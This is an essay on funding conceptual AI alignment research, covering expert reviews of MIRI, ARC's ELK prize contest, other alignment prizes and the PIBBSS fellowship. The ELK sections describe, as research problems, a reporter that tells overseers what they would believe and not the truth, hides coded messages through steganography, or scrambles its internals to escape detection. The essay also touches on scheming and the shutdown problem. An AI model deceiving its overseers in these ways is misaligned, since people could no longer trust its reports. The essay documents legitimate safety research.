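# Funding hard-to-evaluate conceptual alignment research: the mechanisms and how they fared

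## Why conceptual alignment research is hard for funders to judge

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Much of the research consists of experiments on existing models. Conceptual alignment research deals with definitions, arguments and mathematics whose results nobody can yet check by experiment. Its questions include what makes a system an agent, how an agent could trust a more capable successor, and when a system's reports about itself would count as honest. Agent foundations is the mathematical part of this work, in which researchers seek formal accounts of agency, decision, self-trust and goals. Charitable donors have funded much of the conceptual research through prizes, fellowships, grants to individuals, long-term support of one institute and public calls for proposals. However they fund it, they have little evidence for judging whether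 it is good.

A few funders recur in this history. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a large funder that mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes many small grants, often to individuals. Manifund is a website where donors can, among other things, give chosen people budgets to award as they see fit. The FTX Future Fund spent money from the founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that does its own research and funds outside work.

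### What kind of result the money buys

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some projects, evaluators mainly check whether a number went up. Ordinary science adds vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running and how to interpret its result, but data and formal proof constrain the answers. Evaluators of conceptual research have neither when they must judge it, so they rely on thought and argument, with no later result to correct them. Carlsmith leaves relativity out of this category, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also leave the category when it becomes testable. Discussions of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal, began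 as theory, but researchers can now test some of the hypotheses on real models.

The boundary between conceptual and empirical research is not sharp. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter started from an online search that had returned very different figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed. Still, a biologist with conflicting figures can run more experiments.

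A theorem in the 2025 paper *General agents contain world models* illustrates the difficulty. The paper proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it can pursue a sufficiently varied set of simple goals with bounded regret, meaning that its performance falls short of the best possible by no more than a set amount. The proof recovers this world model from the agent's goal and its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Planning, by comparison, derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model.

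A referee can check that proof, but a funder interested in safety wants to know whether real systems satisfy the bound, and whether extracting their world models would make them any safer. The AI Security Institute paper *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks like checking a proof "crisp", because experts reliably agree on the answer. Deciding what a paper implies is a "fuzzy" task, on which reasonable experts may differ.

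The other typical product is a clarified concept, such as "scheming". Bowkis and colleagues apply the word to an AI agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which excludes an agent that occasionally games a test. Their definition is wider than some earlier ones, which covered only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The choice of definition matters because it determines which experiments count as evidence of safety, but no measurement can show that one definition is the right one.

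In one empirical project, by contrast, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to test whether weak supervision could draw out the stronger model's abilities. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the fraction of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's ceiling that the trained model closes. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the trained model scores 75 (invented figures), it has recovered 75 per cent of the gap. It is unclear what that percentage implies for systems more capable than any human, but a funder can at least see whether the method beat the previous one. Work is legible when an outsider can easily assess its quality from its outputs, and illegible otherwise.

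### What a funder can observe

The difficulty starts with the proposal. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes his own research as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next, and he adds that the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. An honest application for such work can describe a confusion and a direction, but it can promise few milestones. Bowkis and colleagues class choosing between directions as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

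So funders ask experts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of how it did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the best-known agent-foundations agenda. MIRI submitted five papers or results. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, divided up four of the papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. One paper had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

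Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research. Some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and declined to give $1.5 million a year for two years.

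MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not the research had made progress. If that was right, their unenthusiastic reviews could not show whether the work was good, though MIRI, as the applicant, had an interest in believing this. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the review procedure. It renewed the grant in 2017, with $3.75 million over three years, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* referred back to the same difficulty in evaluating technical quality.

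More reviewers would not have resolved the deeper disagreement over the value of the whole programme. MIRI's leaders believed that without significant progress on such problems, advanced AI would very probably cause catastrophe. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) put the chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 20 per cent, if it matured and little other alignment work took place. Allowing for other alignment research, he lowered the figure to about 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy staff, advisers and MIRI commented on his draft, and some of the comments conflicted. When he published it, he thought parts were very likely mistaken but did not know which.

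A researcher's record does not remove the difficulty, because funders must judge earlier conceptual work by the same uncertain methods as the new proposal, and a newcomer has no record. Open Philanthropy gave weight to MIRI's past work. Its staff and advisers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having set out the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, in public writing from 2001 onwards. But that was a different kind of achievement from the theorems that the new money would fund.

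Funders can also look at whether other researchers later use the work. Dewey counted the shortage of strong advocates among AI researchers as evidence against MIRI's programme, since he would have expected some of them to recognise good basic science. Yet he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. The opinions of a few people he trusted thus led him to discount low uptake in philosophy, though he had counted it against MIRI's programme in AI.

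Conceptual research also takes a long time to be put to use. In February 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extended the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and face chance events. That is quick for theory, but it isn't evidence that anybody has used the result to make a system safer. Altair wrote in 2025 that after more than three years he did not yet have a theory ready to check, and that he would not be surprised if it took a few more. After three years, a project that will succeed in its eighth can look the same to an outsider as one that never will. Whole disciplines have followed dead ends in this way. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel. Physicists were able to correct that mistake because they had experiments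 to test it, but the idea survived until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

### An illustration: the same quality, different noise

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows what weak signals do to a funder's ranking. Suppose each proposal has a true quality *q*, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the funder sees only a score *s*, equal to *q* plus independent normal noise of variance *v*. The best estimate of quality given the score is then

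E[*q* | *s*] = *s* / (1 + *v*).

Let *v* be 0.25 for empirical proposals and 4 for conceptual ones. True quality has the same spread in both groups.

| | Empirical | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 4 |
| Expected quality at a score of 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Score needed for an expected quality of 1.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Proposals that reach that score | about 1 in 27 | about 1 in 5,800 |

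In each group, about one proposal in eighteen has a quality of 1.6 or more. But a funder who ranks proposals by expected quality and sets the bar at 1.6 will regularly fund empirical projects and almost no conceptual ones. This happens even if the funder is unprejudiced and discounts each score by the correct amount, because the correct discount is larger for work that is harder to evaluate.

Averaging several judges' scores reduces noise only to the extent that their errors are independent. Sixteen independent judges, each with a noise variance of 4, would bring the variance of the average down to 0.25 and put the two groups level. But sixteen qualified judges are hard to find for agent foundations, and those who exist have often read the same essays and talked to the same people. If half of each judge's noise variance is common to all of them, the noise variance of the average stays above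 2 however many judges are added, and an average score of 2 never implies an expected quality above about 0.67.

### Whether illegibility is a mark of weak work

The calculation assumes that conceptual proposals are as good on average as empirical ones. Some critics deny this, and argue that outsiders find conceptual work hard to judge because it is unclear or produces little.

Altair made the disagreement public in an essay on the forum LessWrong in August 2025. He argued that agent foundations is neither mathematics nor science as people usually understand them. Its researchers want to understand something in the world, which pure mathematicians do not have to do. But they cannot experiment on powerful agents, which do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build just for an experiment. He compared the field with the theory of computation, much of which people worked out before computers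 existed.

The highest-voted reply came from an anonymous commenter who disclaimed any involvement in AI safety. The commenter wrote that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. The commenter also argued that humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like and can both be studied now, so we have little reason to trust a theory of agency about future machines if it explains nothing about either. In the commenter's view, a researcher who cannot think of a relevant experiment also cannot find out that the theory is wrong. The commenter suggested that nobody had managed to explain the field well because the field does not make sense.

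In response, another commenter, aysja, listed ideas that began in first-principles reasoning, from Einstein's thought experiments to Turing machines, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that those ideas became established when scientists tested them. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory and asked for one testable prediction. Cole Wyeth answered that he had predicted language models would approximate a mathematical ideal of prediction reasonably well without extra training. They apparently did, though he called the wider argument very loose. Richard Ngo, whose older sceptical remarks the critic had quoted, said he now held something close to the position he used to criticise.

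Altair denied that his work has no contact with reality. He wrote that he tests his assumptions against what he knows of the world and will look for applications once a theory makes strong claims. He had also drawn a comparison with computing, writing that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, one recalling from a biography that Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and Altair conceded that he was not very confident. The correction matters because Turing had a precise question to answer, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for theirs. A sympathetic response that November, *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, defended the field as an attempt to build a paradigm by thought experiment, and proposed replacing "agents" as its central object with "outcome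 influencing systems".

The critics are partly right. Poor communication alone does not explain the reception of MIRI's papers, since Dewey found that the reviewers had generally described them accurately and had admired parts of them. But a lack of experiments does not by itself show that research is weak when its subject does not exist yet. When making a grant, funders have trouble telling noisy signals from weak work, because both lower the quality they should expect. If the signals are noisy, a large batch of conceptual grants should eventually turn out to contain about as many excellent projects as an empirical batch chosen with no better information, whereas if the work is weak, it will contain few.

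### Four tests for a funding mechanism

Nobody has run that comparison, and most of what is known about outcomes comes from self-reports by funders and grantees. An outsider who cannot judge the research can still ask four cruder questions.

- Did the researcher keep working on such problems for two years or more? Conceptual projects often need longer than one grant, so a mechanism that pays people for six months and then loses them has bought very little, whatever they wrote.
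- Did the line of work continue, with the same people or others? Ideas can outlive a grant, and a person can stay in the field while dropping the idea.
- Did others use the output? A later proof, experiment or definition that depends on it counts for more than praise, and use by strangers counts for more than use by friends.
- Could the funding be renewed? A prize usually ends when the judges pay it. Open Philanthropy left the door open to MIRI in 2016, but warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

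A mistaken programme with a loyal donor could pass the first, second and fourth. Only use by others is even somewhat direct evidence of quality, and it takes the longest to appear.

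## Prize contests for alignment ideas

A prize pays for an idea after someone has had it, so the sponsor does not need to guess which unknown applicants will do good work. Someone still has to judge the idea, which is the hard part for conceptual research. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that made judging easier by announcing in advance what would refute an entry. ARC was then about a year old and consisted of Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI in 2016, and Mark Xu.

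### The diamond in the vault

The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to train a machine-learning model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it already holds the answers. Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra had described the problem in a long report that used an imaginary vault as its main example.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes in video of the vault and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. To do this well, it has to represent much of what is happening in the vault, including things the camera misses. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

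Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the diamond in place. The predictor's internal state may represent the theft, since a model that represents the thief and the screen can predict the video accurately. Whether anyone finds out depends on which kind of reporter training produced. ARC called the honest kind a direct translator, which translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. The dishonest kind is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

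| What happens | What a human would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, such as those in the top two rows. Both reporters are always right on these examples, so they have the same training error, which gives no reason to prefer either one. Adding examples like the bottom row makes the human simulator score better than the honest reporter if the people labelling them are fooled. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a lay explanation from July 2022, applies the point to a chatbot. If the trainers always answer correctly, training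 cannot distinguish a chatbot that tells the truth from one that tells people what they already think.

Better-informed labellers would help only up to a point. ARC allowed the humans in the example to use AI assistants that could run experiments and weigh arguments within a limited computing budget. ARC supposed that, even with this help, the predictor might still represent some facts that the humans could not learn within that budget. A human simulator could then imitate the assisted human.

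### Judging by counterexample

ARC approached the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world where that strategy produces a dishonest reporter. The case can be improbable, but it has to be concrete and consistent. For instance, if the builder proposes rewarding fast reporters, the breaker can describe a world where guessing a human's beliefs takes less computation than translating the predictor's state.

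To make such cases precise, the Alignment Research Center often supposed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed features of the two networks that had made earlier strategies fail. For example, the translation between the networks might be arbitrarily complex while simulating the human remained easy, or tampering with the camera might leave no trace that any later action could reveal. Entrants had to offer a strategy that worked even with all these features present, or argue that some of them were impossible.

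A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived the listed counterexamples, so that the breaker had to come up with a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. Winning the top prize did not require solving the whole problem. ARC also offered prizes between these amounts, including for new counterexamples. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample in the comments, which later entries also had to survive.

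These rules gave judges a firmer basis for assessment than Open Philanthropy's reviewers had with MIRI, because an outsider can read a strategy and its counterexample and see whether the one defeats the other. A good counterexample shows that a strategy can fail, but failing to find one doesn't show that the strategy works, since the judges may not have thought hard enough. ARC also kept discretion over the awards and said the rules were not fully precise.

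### One proposal, taken through

The most popular family of prize-winning entries started from an obvious approach that fails, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The rationale is that a direct translator, unlike a human simulator, gives different answers in two situations that look identical on camera. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. Its answers would then vary as much as the trainer wanted and still be false. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best entries of this kind received only an honourable mention.

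*ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, proposed requiring answers to be useful as well as varied. In this design the predictor has to rely on the reporter's output, so all its knowledge of the room must pass through human concepts. A human simulator would discard whatever the human does not know, such as the theft behind the screen, making the predictions less accurate, while a direct translator would keep everything that human concepts can express. Training for accurate predictions should therefore favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

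The breaker replies that the reporter could use steganography, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. It could pass information to the predictor through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions on which the human is unsure. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 90% chance that the true answer is "yes". Honest answers carry about 0.47 bits of information per question, or 47 bits in all, because a listener could have guessed most of them. If the reporter ignores the truth and uses each answer as one digit of a code, it can send 100 bits, which makes it more useful to the predictor than an honest reporter.

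Entrants could block this by allowing only a few possible answers, thereby removing variation in phrasing, and by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. Varma and Kumar's team suggested penalising entropy, the measure of unpredictability used in the calculation above, assuming that coded answers would have more of it than true ones.

The harder counterexample defeats these defences. The reporter chooses an entire false story that is consistent and plausible to a human, and uses its choice of story as the code. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the dark side of the moon as a simple case, because nothing in the vault constrains what the reporter claims about it. A trainer can rule out questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone has tampered at all. The team agreed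 that an entropy penalty did not solve the general case.

ARC described worlds in which a reporter could compute such a code efficiently, but it did not claim that a reporter always could. Because this was a substantial new assumption, the proposal met the contest's standard, and the team won a prize even though ARC regarded the strategy as broken.

Some readers thought the standard was too strict. One family of entries tried to detect a human simulator by checking whether another model could use its internals to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that a simulator might scramble its internals, and cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would in principle make a program unreadable. A commenter objected that the known versions were impractically slow, citing an estimate of 272 years to evaluate one obfuscated encryption function. An ARC researcher answered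 that the technique, if possible, should multiply the computation required by only a constant factor, while the gap in computation between simulating a human and translating honestly could be larger than any constant. The commenter accepted this as a worst-case argument but still expected the interpreting model to succeed in practice.

They disagree about what the contest measured. A funder who wants to reduce risk presumably wants to know how often a strategy works, and one participant later wrote that ranking proposals by their chance of helping would have been more natural. ARC's method gives no credit to a strategy that would work in nine out of ten possible worlds if the one where it fails is already on the list. This makes judging easier but may discard useful ideas.

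The method still required interpretation. One entrant argued in the comments that the published counterexamples did not apply to a particular submission. The ARC judge first responded to a different version of it, and the two realised only after several exchanges that they had been discussing different documents. The judge then agreed that the idea looked more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, and sketched a possible, still informal counterexample.

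### What the contest paid for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports eight winners, but the list of payments has only seven names. Sam Marks received the largest sum, $20,000, for a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. An entrant known only as "P" received $10,000. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

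ARC had received 197 proposals when the contest closed in mid-February. It awarded no $50,000 prizes, but gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16 per cent of proposals won a prize and another 12 per cent received an honourable mention. The prizes came to $250,000, an average of about $7,800 each. Including honourable mentions, ARC awarded about $1,390 per proposal received.

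If the $274,000 includes the first round, as it appears to, the payout fell from about $2,300 per proposal in that round to about $1,200 afterwards. The growing list of counterexamples may have made prizes harder to win, the later entries may have been weaker, or the judging may have changed. ARC acknowledged that its standards had differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest. It also said that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it did not have time to correct, and that many interesting ideas had won nothing.

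ARC got little new research from the entries. Several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC had underestimated how much entrants' ideas would overlap. A forum moderator, in a notice recommending some of ARC's later work, guessed that people had put hundreds of hours of work and perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars into the contest. The moderator knew of no entry that people considered incredibly promising, except possibly ones ARC had already thought of.

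Besides seeking new ideas, ARC wanted to support people until they understood the problem well enough to contribute, and Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. An ARC employee suggested, as a rule of thumb, that newcomers with a technical degree might well suit alignment research if they could read the report, resolve their confusions and produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours. The employee added that a failed entry did not prove someone unsuited to the work.

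### How entrants responded to the money

One recipient of an early award, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award made them want to try harder. Others found the terms awkward. ARC had first planned to evaluate entries until the end of January but warned that it might stop sooner. A reader with other commitments said this made entering less attractive, because an early close could waste several weeks of spare-time work, and that they would have preferred a firm date. ARC later set the deadline at 15 February.

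The contest may also have slowed the exchange of ideas by giving entrants some reason to withhold their proposals at first. The rules allowed them to post their ideas after the contest, or once ARC had posted a counterexample. One entrant asked whether publishing a proposal immediately would forfeit the prize, and thought immediate publication would be better for science.

ARC also rewarded ideas that people had suggested before the contest. It gave four of these people a total of $11,000: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. One recipient then pointed out that the idea owed something to a comment by Scott Viteri, and asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money.

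The recipient reached that fraction with the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain. The recipient guessed that they would have been about half as likely to have the idea without the comment. If the idea is worth 1, the recipient alone produces an expected value of 0.5, Viteri alone produces 0, and the two together produce 1. The Shapley value averages what each person adds over the possible orders of arrival. Viteri adds 0 if he comes first and 0.5 if he comes second, so his share is 0.25. This method depended on the recipient volunteering an honest guess about where the idea came from, which a judge who sees only the finished entry cannot make.

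### What became of the people and the problem

The evidence on how the contest affected careers is anecdotal. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, later joined ARC and came to lead it. Marks later did alignment research at Anthropic. One participant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on the contest with him. She stayed to train in AI safety and became a research resident at Anthropic, and he thought this happened sooner because of the contest. He recalled weekend retreats devoted to the problem and guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, possibly more than 500.

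These stories fit ARC's hope of attracting people to the field, but they don't show how many would have entered it anyway. Hilton already worked at OpenAI. Several other winners, including Krakovna, Kumar and Abram Demski of MIRI, were already established alignment researchers.

ARC kept working on the problem after the contest. Shortly afterwards, its researchers wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but that they had not met a fundamental obstruction. One of them put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps a third. Later in 2022 ARC published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which it described as an open problem then central to its approach to ELK. The idea is to estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until an argument shows how they are connected, as mathematicians do when they guess at a result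 before proving it. Researchers hoped to use such arguments to explain a model's ordinary behaviour, and then to detect when the model reached the same answer for an unusual reason. None of the prize-winning families of proposals used this as its main strategy, and there is no documented link between any entry and the paper.

By 2025 ARC's work had become more mathematical and easier to check. A researcher who first interned there in 2022 wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since then. Much of the research now concerns mechanistic estimation, which means predicting a neural network's average behaviour from its weights instead of running it on many inputs. ARC wants such methods because an intelligent system might behave well on every input people think to test and still misbehave on others.

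In 2026 ARC turned part of this research into another contest. Contestants receive the weights of a neural network chosen at random, and must estimate its average output over random inputs:

E[*M*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from a standard normal distribution,

where *M* is the network. The obvious method is to run *M* on many samples and average the results, but cutting the typical error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples. Contestants have to beat this within a fixed computing budget, and the score is the mean squared error of their estimates. In the warm-up round the networks had eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC's own methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

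The announcement promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. An entrant, jamesrahenry, put the total at over $150,000 across two phases, including $50,000 for the first. The first phase had closed by 18 August 2026, when *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) catalogued the entrants' published methods. The results on held-out networks, which contestants could not tune their methods against, were still pending.

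A computer can score these entries, so the judges no longer have to look for counterexamples. ARC noted that its earlier prizes were for problems either less central to its agenda or meant more for teaching, whereas contestants could now advance some of its core problems by improving a score. It also encouraged them to use language models. But the score measures performance on random networks, and ARC wants to answer questions about trained ones. It regards even the random case as unfinished, and says that good methods for trained networks are hard to design even when the networks are tiny. The original ELK problem remains unsolved.

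### Two broader contests

ELK posed one problem with elaborate rules, while the AI Alignment Prize accepted work on almost any part of alignment. Christiano funded the prize and ran it with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. In *From Announcement*, the three organisers reported that the first round had drawn far more work than they had dared to hope for, and they tripled the planned $5,000 in prize money. The prize lasted four rounds.

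| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | about $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | about $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

In the final round, Alexander Turner won $7,500 for a method of penalising an AI system's side effects, and Demski and Scott Garrabrant shared $7,500 for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Ryan Carey and Wei Dai received $2,500 each. The organisers then ended the contest because participation kept falling.

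In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement*, a reader argued that they had given up on the prize too soon, because each entrant's chance of winning rises as entries fall, so participation should level off. The table gives this argument mixed support. Entries fell by three quarters over the four rounds even as the average payout per entry rose fivefold, though the last drop, from 12 to 10, was small. Slepnev replied that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that fewer entrants also made the prize less prestigious. He had suggested closing it partly because he did not enjoy running a project that was not growing.

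The ELK contest drew about twenty times as many proposals as the last round of the AI Alignment Prize while paying less per proposal, so money alone does not explain the difference. ARC accepted several proposals per person, and the field had grown by 2022. But ARC had also given newcomers a defined puzzle and offered to tell them by email whether a rough idea might qualify. One participant in the earlier contest thought beginners had dropped out because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce.

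Readers disagreed over whether the AI Alignment Prize had caused any research. One said that most of the winners would have done the work anyway. Turner, a former intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (CHAI, 2019), gave a partial counterexample. He had developed an earlier prize-winning idea in his spare time, perhaps five to ten hours a week, while researching molecule design. He had also written it for his internship application, so the prize was not his only reason.

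Vanessa Kosoy's essay is stronger evidence that the prize prompted new writing. It explained her existing mathematical research agenda and won first prize in the third round, where Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised it as much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. She later said that without the prize she probably would not have written it, or would have written it much later, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems.

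Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the contest within a month and asked people to remind him. They reminded him repeatedly, and eventually one asked whether the write-up had ever appeared.

The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in November 2022 and named their winners in 2023, concentrated on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to build a useful agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. One of the winners on the shutdown problem, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed agents that have no preference between being switched off earlier and later, but can still prefer one outcome to another when the time of shutdown is the same. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to change when it is switched off.

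Thornley's entry led to further work. He published a version of the problem in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, and he and his colleagues trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly as he had described. However, he had an academic post, so he did not need to win another prize to continue.

### Whether prizes suit this research

Prizes are unusually open to people the sponsor doesn't know. "P" won $10,000 from ARC without giving a public name, though such anonymity would be a serious obstacle in most grant applications. A contest also lets a sponsor see work before paying for it, instead of having to judge a proposal that can promise few milestones. Contests can also bring out ideas that a researcher has been keeping back, as Kosoy's essay suggests.

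The sponsor passes that risk to the entrants. More than 70 per cent of ELK proposals earned nothing. Karnofsky estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on his. If that was typical, the average payout across all proposals was roughly $46 to $70 an hour. Cotra thought that somebody with her background might need about 40 hours of work for each $5,000 prize, or $125 an hour, but she had written part of the report and often talked to Christiano. People with savings or a salary can more easily afford to risk unpaid work than the outsiders whom prizes are supposed to reach.

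Short deadlines also favour work on problems that are already well defined. An entrant could attack ELK in 30 hours because ARC had already spent months defining it, and ARC's donors had paid for those months. In much of agent foundations, researchers like Altair are still spending years looking for the right question. A contest could reward them at the end, but its organisers would have to know what they were looking for. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports larger prizes, with two first prizes of $50,000. Both went to essays that a judge can read in an afternoon, one arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI soon and the other critiquing an analogy between evolution and AI training.

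Judging also takes time away from research, because the people best able to judge an entry are usually those whose own research the field most needs. ARC had two such judges for 197 proposals. Slepnev thought the AI Alignment Prize was a good use of money and that its main drawback was the time it took. The 2026 contest takes less of judges' time because a computer does most of the scoring, but few conceptual problems can be scored that way yet.

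The main weakness of prizes is that they don't support researchers for long. Even the largest ELK award, $20,000, would support a researcher for only a few months, while a grant can pay a salary for a year. One commenter on the AI Alignment Prize suggested that prizes might work if they were large and frequent enough for a productive researcher to live on. At ELK's average payout, a researcher would have to submit about 58 proposals a year to earn $80,000. Another commenter thought that sponsors should promise at the start to keep awarding prizes for a substantial time, since people are more likely to take on an idea that needs six months of work if they can rely on a reward at the end. The AI Alignment Prize's sponsors announced its rounds one at a time, so they never tested this.

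During the discussion, Slepnev changed his mind and concluded that a prize for the best work was probably not the best use of the money, and that it would be better to bring in more people. He based this on comments including Turner's account of working on an idea in his spare time, which resembled how Slepnev had got into the field. He wrote that beginners needed gradual rewards and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might do more good.

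## Interdisciplinary fellowships

The subsidy for study and mentoring that Slepnev had in mind resembles a fellowship, which pays a person for a fixed period regardless of the research results. Funders still cannot tell in advance which ideas are good. They pay organisers to choose promising people, and mentors judge the ideas as they develop.

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) in 2021. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship keeps the old name. Its founders bet that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, evolving populations or human institutions already know things that would help make AI safe. One fellow, Matthew Lutz, had studied collective behaviour in predatory army ants. He ran experiments to find out what a group of language models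 could do that a single, more powerful model could not. Ant colonies evolved and language models did not, so the comparison can suggest hypotheses, but they have to be tested on the models themselves. PIBBSS told its fellows to watch for such differences.

### How the fellowship works

PIBBSS mainly wants doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, though it accepts people with similar experience and no degree. Applicants send a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words. They don't need a project when they apply. They develop one with PIBBSS during the interviews, when PIBBSS also matches them with an AI safety mentor. A neuroscientist who is new to alignment therefore doesn't have to write a convincing alignment proposal, but PIBBSS has to choose fellows mostly by judging the person.

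In the first year, fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the fellowship began. They then worked on their projects for twelve weeks, with regular check-ins, visiting speakers and two retreats. PIBBSS paid them $3,000 a month and helped with travel and housing. It later estimated that each additional fellow cost about $30,000 for three months. At the 2022 rate, the stipend would make up $9,000 of that.

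The format has changed little since. According to PIBBSS (2026), the first winter cohort of about 20 researchers will spend November 2026 to February 2027 in Cape Town, again with $3,000 a month and accommodation. PIBBSS counts more than 73 alumni.

### What the first three cohorts produced

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Where they worked | Mostly remote, with an optional stay in Prague | Half remote, then six weeks in Prague | Three months in London |
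| Projects mainly about current machine learning | 7 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 8 of 12 |

The last row is a rough count based on PIBBSS's own categories for 2022 and its project descriptions for later years. Several projects could be classified either way.

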